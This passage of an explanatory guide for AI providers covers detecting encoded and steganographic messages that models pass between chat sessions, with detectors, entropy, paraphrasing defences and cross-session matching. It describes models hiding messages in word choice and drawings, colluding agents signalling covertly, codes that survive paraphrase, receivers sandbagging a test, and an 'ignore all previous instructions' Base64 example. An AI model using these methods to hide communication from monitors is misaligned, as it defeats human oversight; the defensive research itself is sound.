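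The computation needed to decode a message also limits what a monitor can guess. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, gave Fable 5.1 a centuries-old cipher of 64 numbers, with no key. The model reached a solution without human help, but it took 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens. At that rate, a million messages would take 176 billion tokens. A receiving session in an ordinary chat is also unlikely to use 176,000 tokens to decode a message, so a provider can reasonably begin with schemes that a model can solve quickly.

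Properly used encryption can't be broken by guessing, however much computing power a monitor has. Suppose a random key that is never reused turns "Hi" into "nlI=". A monitor without the key can't work out the message, because other keys of the same length would turn the same bytes into "No" or "Go".

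## Find and decode visible encodings in a single message

Unlike encrypted text, Base64, hexadecimal and most other codes that a carrier might paste have no key, so an ordinary program can find them in a message and reverse them. An encoding detector does this in five steps:

1. Normalise a copy of the message, and list the invisible characters in the original.
2. Find candidate blocks, which are stretches of text whose characters and length fit a known encoding.
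3. Measure how random each block looks.
4. Decode each block, check whether the result makes sense, and look inside the result for further blocks.
5. Pass the decoded text to the content classifier that already checks ordinary messages.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on text that users carry between sessions. The error rates below come from filters for jailbreaks, malicious files and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads), so they are only a rough guide to a detector's performance on carried text.

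### Normalise the text and list invisible characters

Unicode has several versions of many letters. The full-width characters "ＳＧｋ＝" don't match a pattern written for "SGk=", although a model may read both. NFKC normalisation replaces such variants with a standard form, which turns the first string into the second. It also turns "10²" into "102", so the detector should search a normalised copy but keep the original.

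NFKC leaves zero-width characters in place, so the detector has to look for them separately. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of characters that software should not display if it doesn't support them. The list includes almost all formatting characters and all variation selectors, which are invisible characters that set how the character before them looks, such as whether an emoji is plain or coloured. Unicode has 256 numbered variation selectors, so a single one can carry a byte of hidden data.

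This published list is safer than one made by checking what appears on a screen. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and formatting characters had no visible effect when tested in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, but warns that some of them may show up in other programs. The Consortium's list leaves out control characters, so a detector should add them, except for tabs and line breaks.

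*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and normalised text, logging every character that normalisation removes or replaces, and raising an alert when control or formatting characters appear only in the raw text.

Deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary writing. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. Many emoji contain joiners, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters, which are invisible copies of keyboard characters.

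A detector should check where each invisible character appears. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed a testable list of "misplaced" characters. It includes a variation selector with no suitable character before it, a tag character outside a valid emoji, and almost any invisible character that immediately repeats. They want programs to display misplaced characters as a missing-character symbol, partly because attackers can use them for prompt injection. The Unicode Consortium's draft summary, *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), lists new definitions and requirements for variation selectors.

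The earlier example hid "Hi" in "See you at noon" with sixteen zero-width characters. If someone inserts all sixteen in one place, four zero-width spaces stand in a row, and the rule against repetition catches them. If they put one in each of the sixteen positions around the fifteen visible characters, no two are adjacent, so that rule misses them. But six of the sixteen are zero-width non-joiners. The Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers such as web addresses allow these only in scripts whose letters join or combine, which excludes the Latin alphabet. A detector can apply the same restriction to chat messages.

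The hidden text is often easy to recover. Each tag character's code point is an ordinary character's code point plus a fixed number, so subtracting that number restores the ordinary character. When a message contains two kinds of zero-width character, the detector can read one kind as 0 and the other as 1, then try the reverse.

The result may be harmless, because a user who copies text with invisible metadata attached will carry the metadata along without knowing it. Freytag and colleagues were responding partly to proposals in other standards to attach such metadata using variation selectors.

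### Find candidate blocks

CyberChef, a free tool from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, looks for Base64 with a pattern that matches groups of four characters from the Base64 alphabet and allows "=" only at the end. The pattern requires at least one full group before any "=", so it misses "SGk=". It also matches the ordinary word "password", whose eight letters make two groups.

A minimum length reduces such accidental matches. *cyberchef recipes*, a practitioner's collection of patterns, matches only runs of at least 30 Base64 characters or 10 hexadecimal digits. Very few English words have 30 letters, but the 30-character minimum would also miss "U2VlIHlvdSBhdCBub29u", the 20-character Base64 form of "See you at noon". A detector that decodes every candidate can use a lower minimum, because decoding exposes most accidental matches. For example, "password" decodes to six bytes, and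 only one of them, a comma, is a printable character.

The pattern also has to tolerate small changes. Some versions of Base64 use "-" and "_" instead of "+" and "/", some leave out the final "=", and copying may add spaces or line breaks.

Patterns that match an encoding's alphabet can't detect a code that uses ordinary letters. A Caesar cipher, for example, moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, turning "See you at noon" into "Vhh brx dw qrrq". *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects such text by measuring the average number of characters per token. A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually has a single token for a common word but splits an unfamiliar string into short fragments. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage from a speech takes 128 tokens in English and 294 in a Caesar cipher, so the average falls from 4.8 characters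 per token to 2.1.

They tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. The best cutoff was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, and it distinguished Base64 from plain prompts with 99.4% to 99.8% accuracy. For a message that is only partly encoded, they move a window of a few tokens along the text and apply the test at each position.

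These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the cutoffs on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, and their harmless examples were all English prompts. The figures do not measure how often the method would flag a pasted error log or a list of web addresses, which also break into short tokens.

The method performed much worse on Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text has few characters per token. It therefore also uses the older GPT-2 tokeniser, which splits many non-Latin characters into several pieces, to recognise these scripts and skip messages written in them. This prevents false alarms but leaves codes based on Chinese or Arabic characters undetected.

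### Measure entropy, but don't rely on it

Character entropy measures how varied and evenly spread the characters in a string are. The formula is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the string that each different character makes up, and the sum runs over all of them. If every character is the same, *H* is 0. If a string uses 64 characters equally often, *H* is log₂ 64, or 6 bits per character.

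Long random Base64 strings approach 6 bits of entropy per character, while hexadecimal, which has 16 digits, cannot exceed 4. English text is also near 4, because it uses more characters than hexadecimal but uses them very unevenly. Entropy can therefore distinguish long random Base64 from English, but not hexadecimal from English.

Short strings are harder still, as the three forms of one message show:

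| Form | Text | Characters | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | See you at noon | 15 | 3.0 |
| Hexadecimal | 53656520796f75206174206e6f6f6e | 30 | 3.1 |
| Base64 | U2VlIHlvdSBhdCBub29u | 20 | 3.8 |

All three are below the usual figure for English, so a cutoff high enough to pass ordinary English would also pass all three. The length of a string also limits its entropy. A 40-character string contains at most 40 different characters, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Random Base64 of that length usually repeats some characters, so its entropy averages about 4.8 bits. A cutoff of 5 would miss most such strings, even though 5 is well below Base64's theoretical maximum of 6 bits.

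Compressibility, which is how much a program such as gzip can shrink a text, has similar problems. Random hexadecimal shrinks by about half because each digit takes eight bits but conveys only four. A long English text can shrink by about as much because its words and phrases repeat. If a text has only a few dozen characters, the compressor may add more bytes than it saves.

Both measures work better on decoded bytes, where English has patterns that a random key lacks. On the original block, they mainly help decide what to decode first when time is short.

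### Decode and check

The best test of a candidate block is to decode it and see whether the result is readable. A byte has 256 possible values, and 95 of them are printable ASCII characters, meaning the letters, digits, punctuation marks and space of a basic English keyboard. If *n* bytes are random, the probability that all of them are printable is

(95/256)ⁿ

One test for encoded text is whether a Base64 block decodes entirely to printable ASCII characters. A 40-character block holds 30 bytes, and the probability that 30 random bytes are all printable is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹³. Access keys and hashes (fixed-length fingerprints of files) are effectively random, so they almost never pass the test, while encoded English nearly always does. Entropy separates the two far less well, because both can look like a jumble of letters and digits.

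The test is weak for very short blocks. Two random bytes, the length that "SGk=" decodes to, are both printable about 14% of the time, while nine random bytes are all printable about once in 7,500 times. Decimal numbers can also look like hexadecimal. A pair of decimal digits read as hexadecimal represents a printable character if it begins with 2 to 7, so about 8% (0.6⁵) of random ten-digit numbers decode to five printable characters. A detector should therefore require more evidence before it treats a phone number as a message.

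The printable-character test also rejects several kinds of meaningful data:

- **Text in other scripts.** Computers usually store a Russian letter as two bytes, neither of which is printable ASCII. The detector should therefore also accept valid UTF-8, the standard way of storing Unicode text. Thirty random bytes form valid UTF-8 about once in 30 million times, so this test is weaker but still useful.
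- **Images.** Most file types begin with fixed bytes. Every PNG image in Base64 starts with "iVBORw0KGgo", for example. The detector can use these bytes to identify an image and send it to the provider's image checks.
- **Compressed data.** A gzip file in Base64 usually starts with "H4sI". The detector can decompress it and test the contents, with a limit on size because a tiny file can expand enormously.

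CyberChef combines these checks in an operation called Magic. It tries every decoding whose pattern fits, then looks for known file types, valid UTF-8 and low entropy. It also compares byte frequencies with those typical of 38 languages, or 245 if the user chooses the longer list. This comparison would help reject the phone number, although byte frequencies are unreliable in very short texts.

Blocks that fail every check may be keys, hashes, encrypted messages or files of an unknown type. "nlI=", the encrypted "Hi", is one such block. The detector can report only that it found a block it could not read.

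### Decode again, up to a limit

Users can encode a message more than once. For example, "Hi" in Base64 is "SGk=", and encoding that again gives "U0drPQ==". Decoding once returns "SGk=", which contains only printable characters, so a detector that stopped there would count the block as readable and miss "Hi". The detector should search each decoded result for new candidate blocks, including very short ones.

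CyberChef searches decoded results recursively, up to a maximum depth set by the user. rxchef, a port of this operation, stops after three levels by default. Three is probably enough for most pasted text, but it is a convention rather than a tested optimum. If a block still looks encoded at the limit, the detector should record that instead of reporting the message as clean.

Trying more decodings also produces more false positives. CyberChef's intensive mode flips the bits of each result in 255 different ways, in case someone used a one-byte key. A random nine-byte string has a 1 in 7,500 chance of looking printable, but trying 255 variations of each string produces an average of about one printable result for every 30 strings. This mode suits an analyst with a single suspicious message better than a program that checks millions.

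### Repair Base64 that a model wrote badly

A single wrong character in Base64 text damages at most two bytes of the decoded message, because each character represents six bits, which lie within one byte or across two neighbouring bytes. The rest of the message stays readable, so the detector should accept a result that is mostly printable instead of rejecting it for one or two bad bytes.

A missing or extra character shifts everything after it, so the detector should decode the block four times, once from each of its first four characters.

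In the earlier example, a carrier missed one character of the code for "See you at noon", leaving "UVlIHlvdSBhdCBub29u". Decoding from the first, second or third character gives mostly gibberish. Starting at the fourth leaves "IHlvdSBhdCBub29u", which decodes to " you at noon", so only "See" is lost. The detector should mark that word as missing rather than guess it, because a guess could put a wrong name or number into the record.

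If the damage is in the middle, one starting point will give the readable text before it and another the text after it. The detector can keep the readable stretches and join them in order. Trying four starting points makes an accidental match at most about four times as likely, which hardly matters for a stretch of 30 bytes but could matter for a stretch of six.

Repair can't correct spelling mistakes that the model made before or during encoding. If the model wrote valid Base64 for a misspelled word, the decoder returns the misspelled word, and the content classifier has to handle it.

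### Pass the decoded text to the content classifier

Encoding is not in itself a sign of harm. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) illustrates this with a pair of examples for training safety filters. The risky example is a request for a model to decode and carry out a Base64 instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The harmless one is a request to decode and display "Hello World". A filter that blocked all Base64 would block the harmless request too.

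*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that finds Base64 in a prompt, replaces it with plain text and adds the label "DECODED". A classifier then evaluates the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Without the decoding step, the classifier detects encoded prompts poorly because their embeddings resemble those of harmless text.

The alternative is to train the classifier to recognise disguised text directly, but this can cause many false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small safety model trained on Russian and English text, including harmful and harmless examples disguised in eight ways. The model wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in their normal form, but 26.2% of those that looked as if they had been typed with the keyboard set to English, a common accident that turns "привет" ("hello") into "ghbdtn".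 Over several rounds of training, changes that caught more disguised harmful requests repeatedly caused more false alarms on disguised harmless ones, and changes that reduced those false alarms missed more harmful requests.

Oblakov and colleagues describe disguises that change spelling, letter case and keyboard layout, so their exact rates may not apply to Base64. Their results still suggest that a program should reverse a known encoding before a classifier judges the content.

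An ordinary content classifier may still not flag a relayed message. The "Engaged Nonviolence" doctrine in the Base64 conversation that Lopez recorded prohibited lethal force, so a filter for violence or weapons would probably have passed it. To detect relays, the detector should therefore report separately that a message contained readable encoded text, whether or not the classifier flags it.

### What perplexity filters add

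A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. The model reads the message and gives the probability of each token, based on the tokens before it. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and high for gibberish. A filter can score a whole message at once, or score it one short window at a time so that a strange passage stands out from the ordinary text around it.

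The filter needs no list of encodings, so it might notice a newly invented code. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that such filters caught every one of the garbled jailbreak prompts produced by an automated search. But the filters also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts on average, which is far too many for a check on everyday chats.

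Perplexity alone is a poor way to recognise encodings. When Zychlinski and Kainan compared plain and encoded prompts using three small models, perplexity did not clearly separate the two until they added characters per token as a second measure. One likely reason is that some encodings are easy to predict. A binary message contains only zeros and ones, so the model has few options for what comes next.

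Ordinary code, web addresses and mathematical notation can score high on perplexity, and so can text in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data. Fluent text scores low even when its purpose is harmful. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 fluent prompts at five cutoffs, and the filter flagged none of them at any cutoff. A message hidden in fluent prose would probably pass too.

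### What model judges add

A language model can also read a suspicious passage with the text around it and judge whether it is harmless. This is slower than matching patterns, so it makes sense to use the model only on messages that a faster check has flagged.

The clearest measurements come from *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which screened the instruction files that people download for AI coding agents. It tested 1,500 harmless files and 150 malicious ones that researchers had written by hand. A program with 530 patterns caught 90% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 27.1% of the harmless ones. When GPT-5.4-mini then judged the passages that the patterns had matched, the share of harmless files wrongly flagged fell to 1.13%. The judge also cleared some of the malicious files, which reduced the share caught to 76.9%.

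Most of the remaining false alarms were harmless Base64 in code examples and documentation. Yang and colleagues describe no separate decoding step, so the judge apparently had to decode each string itself or decide without knowing its content. Giving the judge the decoded text might have avoided some of these errors, though Yang and colleagues did not test that. The system also missed some malicious files that used zero-width characters, even though it had a pattern for clusters of them.

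The judge was inconsistent. Three runs on the same files produced 7, 24 and 20 false alarms, and the provider may have updated the model between runs. A detector that relies on a judge therefore needs retesting over time, even if its code doesn't change.

A judge is also limited by what its model can read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity. The test used five ciphers that the model, a version of Llama 3.1, had not learned. The probes scored about 60% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, apparently because the model did not understand the text, so its internal activity contained almost nothing for them to detect. Decoding public encodings with a program avoids this problem.

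A detector that does well on ordinary prose can do badly on other material. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared prompt-injection detectors on harmless output from software tools, such as records in JSON, a common data format. False positive rates ranged from 0% to more than 90%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the tool outputs in one benchmark. These detectors were not looking for encodings, but users often paste similar material into chatbots, so a provider should test its own detector on logs, code, configuration files and text in many languages.

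Symbol art is particularly hard to assess. Pictures made from punctuation, rows of decorative emoji and mathematical signs can have high perplexity and few characters per token, just like the symbolic messages in Lopez's collection. None of them has a correct decoding to check a judge's reading against, and nobody seems to have published a false positive rate for this kind of text. It is safest to label it as symbolic writing, keep the original characters, and not treat a model's interpretation as the content of the message.

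## Test ordinary-looking text for a hidden message

A model can hide a message in its choice of ordinary words. The resulting text contains no coded block, reads fluently and has normal entropy, so it will probably pass every check for visible encodings. If a user copies a paragraph about gardening from session A into session B, for example, an investigator can compare it with paragraphs that contain no hidden message, or test how it changes the model's behavior in session B.

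### Compare the text with innocent text

In the standard textbook problem, two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they send. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden knows how likely each possible text is when a prisoner writes innocently (the distribution *P*_C) and how likely it is when the prisoner hides a message (*P*_S), and must decide which distribution produced the letter. Relative entropy measures how far apart the two are:

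*D* = Σ *P*_C(*x*) log₂ [*P*_C(*x*) / *P*_S(*x*)]

The sum runs over every possible text *x*. Cachin calls a hiding scheme perfectly secure if *D* is 0, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. When *D* is small, the warden must accept many errors. For example, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss at least a fraction 2^(−*D*) of the hidden messages.

Suppose a model starts half of its innocent replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". When it hides a message, it uses "Sure" for 0 and "Certainly" for 1, and 80% of the message's bits are zeros. *D* is then about 0.32. A detector that flags every "Sure" catches 80% of the coded replies and wrongly flags 50% of the innocent ones. If the same source sends many coded replies, a detector can judge them together. At a fixed false positive rate, the lowest possible miss rate then eventually falls by about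 a fifth with each additional reply.

Encryption removes even this trace because a random key, like the one that turned "Hi" into "nlI=", makes zeros and ones equally likely. The coded replies then start with "Sure" exactly half the time, so *D* is 0 and any rule flags the same share of coded and innocent replies.

The test also needs a sample of innocent text, and nobody has a trustworthy one for model output. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting one is circular, because it requires already knowing which outputs contain hidden messages. The paper discusses models' written reasoning, but chat replies have the same problem. A provider could generate fresh replies from its own model for comparison, but the replies of a persona that a user has shaped for weeks differ greatly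 in style from those of a fresh session, so the test might only detect that style.

Short messages are hard to find even with clean samples, and a single bit can be enough to tell session B "yes" or "no". In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) had two small models write ordinary replies and then made coded versions of them. One code controlled the choice of almost every token. Another swapped a few words for synonyms and carried only one to four bits. They trained a detector on 17 features, mostly measures of how predictable the text was, and set its cutoff to flag about 1% of clean replies. It flagged 51 of 104 replies with the token code but only one of 104 with the synonym code, the same number as among the clean replies.

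### Compare what two models gain from the text

Because a hidden message is useful only if the reader can act on it, Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much the text helps each of two models with the same task. One is the receiver, which may know the code, and the other is the sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it.

The **usable information** in a text is the improvement in a model's best achievable score when it can read the text:

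*I* = (score with the text) − (score without it)

The **steganographic gap** is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

Δ = *I*_receiver − *I*_sentinel

Suppose an investigator suspects that paragraphs from session A secretly name one of two products for session B to recommend. The investigator collects 100 paragraphs for which the right product is known and asks both models to name it:

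| | Accuracy without the paragraph | Accuracy with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap between the receiver's 40-point gain and the sentinel's 10-point gain is 30 percentage points. The sentinel's gain comes from clues it could find without the code. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives 0.75, so three-quarters of the useful information was available only to the receiver.

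The scores without the text matter because one model may be better at the task. If a weaker sentinel improved from 40% to 80%, it would gain 40 points, as the receiver did. The gap between their gains would be zero, even though the receiver's final score was higher.

The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some models' reasoning with Rot13, a Caesar cipher that leaves digits unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the original question, because the numbers were enough to answer it. It rose sharply when the task was to find remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. An investigator who used only the first task would have missed the scrambled remarks.

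### Six codes in loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on ordinary-looking summaries of loan applications. In their data, the correct decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones, but the summaries could not mention nationality. The applicants' finances alone indicated the correct decision only about 70% of the time.

The researchers trained a model to hide the applicant's nationality in a summary and, as the receiver in a separate session, to make the decision from that summary. They did this with six codes, and the receiver reached 100% accuracy with each. The sentinel, trained on 1,500 normal summaries, scored 68.2% on other normal summaries.

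| Code for English / Welsh applicants | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap (points) | Receiver's accuracy after mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals / lower case | 48% | 52 | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered list / dashes | 66% | 34 | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" / "job" | 73% | 28 | 84% | 38% |
| Active / passive sentences | 74% | 27 | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary / invented concerns about missing information | 52% | 48 | 100% | 95% |
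| Same facts put favourably / unfavourably | 72% | 28 | 100% | 100% |

Each gap in the table is the difference between the two models' accuracies. This matches the definition as long as both models would be equally accurate without a summary.

The last two columns show the results of another test for codes, which is to paraphrase a text and see whether it becomes less useful. Anthropic has used a version of this test on its models' reasoning. The test would have missed the codes in the last two rows, because they are in the summary's content, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. Mild paraphrasing also left the code in the headings intact.

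Differences in writing style can inflate the gap. The summaries with coded headings were long and cautious, but the sentinel had trained on short bullet lists, and it accepted applicants regardless of their finances. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35. Rewriting did not help with the invented concerns. Anwar and colleagues think the gap in that case is real, because the false details misled the sentinel while the receiver could interpret them.

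The sentinel's training may also have affected the result for favourable and unfavourable wording. In a separate loan experiment, where the tone of the summaries signalled the decision, an ordinary base model scored 88%, the same as the receiver. The sentinel trained on normal summaries may have learned to judge finances and ignore tone. A gap between the receiver and a sentinel therefore shows that this particular sentinel failed to use something in the text, which could be a secret code or a clue that another model would notice.

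The researchers also planted all six codes themselves, and a code that a model developed for itself might be less consistent and easier to disrupt. Every set of summaries in the gap test contained a code, so the experiment does not measure how often the test would flag innocent text in an unusual style. That false positive rate matters when testing text from personas that write about spirals.

### Reword the message and see who reacts

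Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, compares what two agents do with a message instead of how well they answer questions about it. If the exact wording carries a code, rewording the message should change the behaviour of the partner who knows the code but not that of an outsider. The test has four steps:

1. Take the prompt that the partner originally received, including the speaker's message.
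2. Run the partner's model on that prompt several times, then run it again with the message paraphrased.
3. Repeat this with an outsider, a fresh instance of the same model that gets the same public history but none of the partner's private instructions or notes.
4. Measure how much the paraphrase changed each one's actions, and subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

The measure of change is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each action occurs. Suppose the partner keeps its price in 90% of replies to the original message and lowers it in 10%, but after the paraphrase those figures are 30% and 70%. Its change is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. If the outsider behaves the same way both times, its change is 0, and the result is 0.6 - 0 = 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the change that appears when an agent answers the same message twice, because model replies vary at random.

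He tested this in a simulated market where three sellers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash, could message one another. In the coded markets, the first letter of one seller's message was a signal to its partner, where S meant "hold your price" and L meant "lower your price." A script wrote that seller's messages so that the first letter was unrelated to their ordinary meaning.

The result was 0.59 with the code alone. When the speaker also stated an intention in plain words, the result was 0.48 if the words agreed with the letter and 0.53 if they contradicted it. Without a code, the result was between −0.10 and −0.01, whether the sellers were independent, shared a reward or openly stated their plans.

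A monitor that read only messages, Claude Haiku 5.5, did much worse. When it read just the speaker's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it wrongly flagged nine of the ten markets with no collusion, because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. It flagged only six of the ten markets that had just the code.

Denamganaï tested two separate agents, whereas Anwar and colleagues measured the steganographic gap using one model that communicated with itself. His test also measures the partner's decisions, so nobody has to prepare questions with known answers. It can show that the partner acted on a code, while a steganographic gap may show only that the partner could have read it.

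But the test cannot detect a code that survives paraphrasing, so it would probably miss the last two codes in the loan table. The evidence is also limited to one model, ten markets per condition and a very simple code that the partner had instructions to follow. Agents that expected the test might find ways to defeat it.

### Apply the tests to a relay

Both methods test whether the receiver has an advantage over a comparable model. A session B that starts blank usually has no advantage over another fresh instance, so the gap would be near zero even with a hidden message, and a gap of zero doesn't rule one out. The gap would probably also be near zero for the drawings in which Fable 5.1 hid messages.

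An investigator can deal with this by choosing a different sentinel. Anwar and colleagues suggest using human readers, or models that approximate their understanding, as a fixed standard. A text would then count as steganographic if it helped a model make decisions in ways it could not help human readers. Including a strong model in the comparison would help distinguish a private code from text that is merely hard for people to read.

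The original methods are more useful when session B has something a fresh session lacks, such as a decoding rule from earlier in the conversation or a persona's stored description. A provider that still has session B's full prompt can run it again with the suspicious text, then give the same text to a fresh instance without the rule or description. It can do this only for sessions it hosts.

The investigator also needs an effect to measure. In the market, the effect was a price. A conversation between personas may not lead to a clear decision, so the investigator would have to choose something to measure, such as whether session B offers to write a recruitment post. The test must stop the model from publishing that post. The effect also has to appear during the test, so a message telling session B to act next month could go unnoticed. A receiver that recognised the test could also hide its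 advantage by deliberately answering badly.

Innocent private language could cause false positives. If a user and a persona have a nickname for a project, a paraphrase that removes the nickname may change session B's reply but not the outsider's. Denamganaï leaves this kind of harmless shorthand to future work.

The tests require too many model replies to be used on every chat. His experiment used 46 replies to test one message, including a check that the agents were paying attention to its meaning, so testing a million messages would take 46 million replies. A reliable result also requires more than one message, and each figure from the market is an average over 40. The tests suit a text that an investigator already has reason to suspect, perhaps because copies of it appear in several linked sessions.

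### Paraphrase text before delivery

A provider can try to destroy a hidden message without detecting it first. A second model can paraphrase the reply before the user sees it, and it could do the same to text that a user pastes into session B.

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. In most of their tests, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 hid random bits in its answers, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answers, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. After paraphrasing, the best codes carried at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 1,000 characters). At that rate, "Hi", which needs 16 bits, would take more than five kilobytes. This limit also depended on a check that penalised odd-looking answers, such as those full of invented acronyms.

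Those models are old, and later codes have done better. Denamganaï cites work by Mathew and colleagues in which one-bit codes, optimised to survive paraphrasing, were still readable more than 90% of the time on a set of maths questions.

Paraphrasing also has drawbacks when the text contains no hidden message. Roger and Greenblatt found that it hardly affected the quality of maths answers but lowered scores on general requests by 8%. They estimated that using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 would add only 5% to the price but 50% to the delay.

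Factual errors are a more serious problem. In the loan experiment, aggressive paraphrasing damaged important content in 16% of the summaries the researchers checked. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. In another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half". Milder paraphrasing preserved the content of 97% of summaries but left most of the codes readable.

Paraphrasing only suspicious replies would leave most users' replies unchanged, but it depends on a good detector. Dimgba and Williams found that paraphrasing every reply stopped the receiver from fully recovering 103 of 104 synonym messages. When they paraphrased only the replies that their cautious detector flagged, they prevented full recovery of only one. With a more sensitive cutoff, they prevented full recovery of 72 but also rewrote 35 of 104 clean replies. In a smaller follow-up, the rewritten replies scored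 about 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, but Dimgba and Williams warn that such scores cannot confirm that facts or code are still correct.

Paraphrasing would do the most harm to users who need exact text, because it can break a program, alter a quotation or ruin a poem. If a user pastes in an essay for proofreading, paraphrasing it first could remove the mistakes they want the model to find. A provider could leave code and quotations untouched, but a model could then hide messages there. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two function calls that work in either order, so their order can encode one bit. A paraphraser would need to analyze the whole program to determine whether swapping them is safe.

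## Connect sessions that share a message or a purpose

A relay leaves the same text in two sessions, but a provider can notice this only by comparing them. It can search for sessions that contain the same message, or group sessions that seem to serve the same purpose even when they have no sentence in common. Text matching dates from the 1990s, and its errors are well understood. Systems that judge purpose across sessions are much newer, and researchers have tested them on users who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, not on coded messages that one model writes for another. Their error rates are a poor guide to how well they would detect relays, but parts of their design can be reused.

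### Compare fragments instead of whole blocks

The simplest search computes a hash of each block and looks for the same hash in other sessions. This finds exact copies but misses a copy with even one changed character, because its hash is different.

Overlapping fragments tolerate small changes. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, compares two texts by the fragments they share, using a measure now usually called Jaccard similarity:

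*J* = (different fragments found in both texts) / (different fragments found in either text)

Suppose session A produces a block of 400 characters, and a program cuts it into overlapping fragments of 20. The first fragment covers characters 1 to 20, the next covers 2 to 21, and the last covers 381 to 400, which makes 381 fragments. The carrier then changes one character in the middle, which changes the 20 fragments that contain it and leaves 361 the same. The two versions together have 381 + 381 − 361 = 401 distinct fragments, so their similarity is 361/401, or about 0.90.

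A missing character does no more damage. The copy then has 380 fragments, of which 361 match, and the similarity is 361/400.

Longer fragments produce fewer accidental matches, but each changed character then alters more fragments. Unrelated blocks of random Base64 will practically never share a 20-character fragment, but unrelated English texts sometimes will, because common phrases such as "at the end of the day" (21 characters) are long enough to produce a match.

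Jaccard similarity is misleading when a user pastes a block into a much longer prompt. A 4,000-character prompt has up to 3,981 different fragments, so an exact copy of the 400-character block gives a similarity of 381/3,981, or about 0.10. Broder's other measure, containment, is the share of the block's fragments that appear in the prompt, which is 1 in this example.

*Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (2022) used fragment matching, with fragments of five characters, to compare comments on scientific papers by referees who were supposed to be independent. In a separate comparison of whole sentences, very few pairs of comments had a similarity above 0.5, so a high score between two referees was worth investigating.

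### Decode before comparing

Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so one extra character at the start of a message changes the entire block:

| Message | Base64 |
|---|---|
| "See you at noon" | U2VlIHlvdSBhdCBub29u |
| The same with a space in front | IFNlZSB5b3UgYXQgbm9vbg== |

The two coded blocks have no three-character fragments in common, but the decoded messages share 13 of their 14 distinct fragments, a similarity of 0.93. A model that adds a short greeting before encoding a message could therefore defeat a search that compares only the coded text.

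Decoding also lets a program match a Base64 block with a hexadecimal version of the same message, or with a plain-text version that the carrier pastes later. Broder similarly recommends removing differences in formatting, punctuation and capitalization from all documents before cutting the text into fragments.

Decoding makes the comparison slightly less tolerant of errors, because the text gets shorter. The 400-character block decodes to 300 bytes, which give 281 fragments if each byte is one character. One wrong Base64 character can damage two neighbouring bytes. That reduces the similarity to 260/302, or 0.86, so a cutoff of 0.90 would miss the copy.

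The provider should also compare the original blocks, because some cannot be decoded. Even when a block is encrypted, the provider can establish that the same text left one session and entered another.

Very short blocks are useless for matching. Anyone who encodes "Hi" gets "SGk=", so finding it in two accounts suggests no connection between them.

### Search many sessions with short fingerprints

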